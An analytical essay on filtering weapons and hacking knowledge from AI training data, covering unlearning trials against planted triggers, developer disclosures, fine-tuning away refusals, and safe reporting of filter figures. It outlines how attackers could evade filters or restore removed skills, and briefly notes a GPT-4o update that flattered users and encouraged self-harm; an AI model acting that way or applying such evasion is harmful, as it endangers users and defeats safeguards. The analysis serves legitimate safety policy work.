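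The closest test comes from Schoepf and colleagues' work on image classifiers. Their method, REM, adds new units to a model that has already learned from bad data. It makes the original units forget the bad images the developer has identified. It then trains the whole network again, sending all of those images through the same group of new units so that those units learn the fault. The developer then deletes the new units.

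In one trial, the developer had identified half of the images with a planted trigger. Before treatment, the trigger worked on 99% of the images that carried it. After treatment, it worked on about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Across three kinds of bad data, with between 10% and 100% of the bad images identified, treated models labeled an average of 81% of the bad images correctly. Retraining without the identified images, which is comparable to filtering, gave an average of 54%.

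This is encouraging, but a trigger is probably the easiest attack to absorb, because every triggered image carries the same pattern and the identified images closely resemble the unidentified ones. The method also needs some identified examples, and no attacker in these experiments adapted to it. The image classifiers were far simpler than language models, and the redirection happened after training.

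An attacker who understood gradient routing would try to teach hazardous knowledge with text as unlike the labeled examples as possible, so that the set-aside weights absorbed little of it. Getting hazardous text into the group labeled harmless would do even more damage, since that group trains only the kept weights. Developers could reduce this risk by labeling text harmless only if it comes from trusted sources, though those sources would also need to cover the useful subjects closest to the hazard.

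Researchers could test whether absorption holds up against an attacker without using anything dangerous. One team could invent facts about a fictional organism and label some of the documents that describe it. Another team could write unlabeled documents that teach the invented facts in the least familiar form it can devise. After training a model on both sets and deleting the set-aside weights, the researchers could ask it about facts that appeared only in the unlabeled documents.

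## What do AI developers filter, and what do they disclose?

OpenAI has filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining data, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports removing text about hacking. Other developers describe their filters in similar terms, but those filters mainly remove pornography and personal data. They rarely publish the figures that would show whether a filter worked.

### What "filtered for safety" can mean

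When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it disclosed that it had filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, so OpenAI had already been filtering data for an earlier model whose weights it kept private.

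OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is vaguer. In a public summary of the training data prepared under the EU's AI Act, the company describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". That could refer to a weapons filter, a pornography filter or both. In the model's safety overview, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to the composition of the pretraining data, but a developer can change the data to improve a model's behavior without removing any hazardous knowledge.

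The company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. In the safety section of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content. The steps it lists are removing duplicates, to make the model less likely to memorize text, and removing sexual content and unnecessary or sensitive personal data. It names no filter for weapons knowledge in that section, but says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

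These steps protect people's privacy and keep pornography out of a model's answers, but none of them would remove a virology protocol. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes blocking websites with a lot of adult or toxic content as common but not standardized. A statement that a developer filters "harmful content" is therefore weak evidence that it filters weapons knowledge.

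Anthropic's published experiment targeted weapons knowledge, but in models that researchers trained specially for it. The experiment shows that the company has the tools, but doesn't show whether Anthropic used them on any particular Claude model.

### What the disclosures leave out

The table compares three releases with O'Brien and colleagues' research models. The accounts of filtering for the three releases come from OpenAI's model card and related paper, Reflection's safety section, and press coverage of Moonshot's model. A dash means that the account gives no figure.

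| Model | Target | Method | Share removed | Recall | Compute | Test of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | CBRN filters from GPT-4o; several biology datasets roughly halved | — | — | — | Comparison with a different model |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | Removal from training text and practice tasks | — | — | — | Comparison with a similar model trained without these measures |
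| Reflection, Beam | Sexual content, personal data, duplicates | Automated filtering | — | — | — | — |
| O'Brien and colleagues, research models | Hazardous biology | Keyword list, then a classifier | 8.42% of pretraining documents with the strong filter | 98% for the keyword list, on an easy test | 0.83% of training compute | Models trained with and without the filter |

This is not a survey of the industry. Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba may disclose more than these companies, or less.

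Developers could report two of the missing figures with almost no effort, because filtering software can count the documents it deletes and the company knows how long its chips ran. The absence of the others is easier to understand, since measuring recall takes expert time and properly testing the filter's effect takes a second training run.

The cost of scanning the text probably doesn't explain why a developer would go without a weapons filter. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 6,000 H100-hours to score 15 trillion tokens would be about 0.3% of that. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token, so by the earlier rule of thumb, scoring its whole corpus with a 395-million-parameter classifier would take about

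0.395 ÷ (3 × 23.4) ≈ 0.6%

of its pretraining compute. Writing the policy, finding experts and deciding how much useful biology to give up are probably harder.

### What OpenAI tested with gpt-oss

*Open Technical Problems* cites an OpenAI study as having found an implementation of filtering "to be ineffective" in gpt-oss. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI applied the CBRN filters and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Their comparison tests only the effect of cutting those datasets, not the effect of the CBRN filters.

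The researchers had no copy of gpt-oss trained on the full biology data, so they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini in the same way. The researchers first trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict.

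This is reasonable evidence that halving the data had no large effect, but halving is very weak filtering, like running a filter with 50% recall on those datasets. It might produce a compute slowdown of only 2×. Two models trained separately can easily differ by more than that for other reasons, and a few similar scores on general tests can't rule out a slowdown that small. Filtering also had only a small effect in Roland and colleagues' half-labeled test.

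The comparison is even less informative about the CBRN filters. OpenAI had built them for GPT-4o, an earlier model, so it may well have used them for o4-mini too. In that case both models lacked the same hazardous text, and comparing them could not show the effect of removing it. If OpenAI did not use them for o4-mini, the result would be evidence against the filters, but other differences between the two models would still make it hard to interpret.

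Wallace and colleagues conclude more cautiously that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and add that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. That follows for the ordinary biology text, which OpenAI cut by half, because if removing half of it made little difference, restoring it should make little difference too. But the reasoning doesn't extend to the text that the CBRN filters removed, since an attacker who found that text could train the model on material that was new to it.

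Most of the study examined how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The team trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web and to solve biology problems. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. These results helped OpenAI decide whether releasing the model would add much to the risk other models already posed. They don't show how much difference the filter made, because the team did not put an unfiltered gpt-oss through the same training.

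Training a second gpt-oss-20b on unfiltered data would settle the matter. OpenAI says the original took just over a tenth of the H100-hours that the larger model did, so the second would need a little over 210,000. At the $4 an hour used earlier, that would cost a little over $840,000.

### Moonshot's filter for hacking

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It also said the model kept its general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

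This comparison is better than the one for gpt-oss because the two versions were similar apart from the safety measures. It still combines two changes, so it can't show how much of the drop came from removing text and how much from removing practice tasks.

The drop also looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%, than by successes, which fell by about a tenth. Neither figure shows how much harder the change makes a real attack, since an attacker can usually try again. If each failure were pure chance, at least one of two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.19² ≈ 96% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because some tasks are probably beyond the model in any number of attempts. Still, a modest drop in the success rate may only slow a patient attacker down.

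The stage at which developers filter data also matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which suggests that the company removed the hacking data from later training, not from K3's original pretraining. If so, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and fine-tuning might quickly restore the missing skill. Moonshot could test this by fine-tuning both versions on the removed data and reporting how long the gap lasts.

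The coding results don't show how much the filter weakened general coding ability, if at all. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 scored 55.95%, but K3.1 Pro had much more post-training. To measure the filter's effect, the company would have to compare general coding in the same two versions it used for the hacking test.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a launch post rather than a technical report, but finds its account of the deliberate reduction in hacking ability unusually frank. That seems fair, because a company that publishes even a small effect gives outsiders something to question, which it would not do by merely saying that it filters.

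### Biological models and cheap labels

Makers of biological models can label data more easily than makers of language models because they can exclude viruses by looking up each sequence's taxonomic category in a public database, without a classifier. The developers of Evo 2 removed viral sequences from its training data, and EvolutionaryScale did the same for the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

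A taxonomic rule is also easy to disclose. If a developer names the database, its version and the excluded categories, anyone can repeat the filtering and calculate the share removed. That share depends heavily on the rule, as Maiwald and colleagues showed with their narrow and broad virus filters.

These labels record where a sequence came from, not whether it is dangerous. A rule that excludes viruses removes many harmless ones and keeps bacterial toxins. It can also miss viral sequences stored under another name. For example, about 8% of the human genome is the remains of retroviruses that inserted their genes into our ancestors' DNA, and databases list it as human. Sequences collected from seawater or soil may have no reliable label.

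Publishing the rule helps an attacker little, because anyone trying to restore a virus model's abilities would think of viral sequences anyway. The bigger weakness is that the sequences are public, so anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on them, as researchers did with Evo 2 and Maiwald's team did with its own models.

### Why closed and open-weight developers have different reasons to filter

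A company that keeps its weights private can use several safeguards at once and change them later. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI can also withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems* reports that it reverted an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A closed developer may therefore think that a pretraining filter permanently removes useful scientific knowledge to reduce a risk it can manage in other ways.

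Open-weight developers lose most of those options on the day of release. Users can switch off any program that screens questions or answers, and developers can't delete the copies that users have downloaded. According to *Open Technical Problems*, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot's weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by November 5, less than two weeks after the announcement. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with the copied weights, although fine-tuning can weaken it.

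Refusal training is less durable. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its abilities. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These results are useful for ordinary users, but they don't measure what knowledge would remain in Beam if someone trained the refusals away.

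Open-weight developers also judge their releases by comparing them with existing models. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Reflection gave Beam a "Limited" risk rating because it found no material increase in risk relative to comparable open-weight models. Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Such comparisons are a sensible way to estimate the harm from one release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available.

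The comparison is a flawed guide to how much to filter, though. If each developer may match or slightly exceed the most capable existing model, the acceptable level of capability rises with every release, and nobody has to remove knowledge that a rival has left in. Such a standard may require little filtering. K3.1 Pro, for example, scored higher on Moonshot's hacking test than its predecessor did, even with the filter.

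Developers also have commercial reasons to filter lightly. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that knows less about exploiting software may be worse at this work. The same conflict arises in biology, but a coding model's customers are more likely to notice weaker security skills.

### What rules require

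Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. For text, the summary form asks for a size band and a general description. The largest band is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so OpenAI can tick it without revealing a more precise size for GPT-6 Astra's corpus. An outsider can learn from OpenAI's description that some safety filtering took place, but not whether the filter targeted weapons knowledge or how well it worked.

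Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure but sets no minimum recall. A fixed minimum would be hard to enforce fairly because each developer would measure recall against its own definition of hazardous text.

AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Such rules could encourage open-weight developers to remove hacking data, since they can't control which countries their weights reach. But the rules would regulate the technology rather than its training data, so developers might comply in other ways.

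### Which figures could developers publish safely?

Developers have good reason not to publish a filter's exact keyword list, its classifier's weights and threshold, or examples of documents it missed. Any of these could help an attacker plant text that the filter will miss, or help an attacker who has the trained model's weights work out which removed text to add back through further training.

Most of the figures missing from the table, such as the share of tokens removed and the compute used, wouldn't identify any removed document or reveal a filter's blind spots. Developers could publish these two figures for each stage of training, which would show whether a company had filtered its pretraining data or only the data for later stages, as may have happened with K3.1 Pro. They could also name the broad targets of their filters, such as "enhancement of pandemic pathogens", without listing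 the topics within them.

An overall recall figure is also fairly safe to disclose, but it means little without the size of the test, its date, and who labeled the documents. If a filter catches 97 of 100 newly collected hazardous documents, its measured recall is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 99%. The true miss rate could be almost three times the reported 3%.

Recall broken down by language and format is more sensitive. If a filter caught only 60% of hazardous documents in one language, publishing that figure would show an attacker where to plant text, but leaving it out would make the overall figure misleading. A developer could publish the lowest recall it found in any group without naming the group, and give the full breakdown to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

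The most informative disclosure would be the scores of two models, trained alike except for the filter, on both the hazardous subject and related useful subjects. For open-weight models, it should also include scores after fine-tuning. These scores could show an attacker that retraining takes little compute, but anyone with the weights can find that out by trying. Publishing them before release would let outsiders object while the developer could still keep the weights private.
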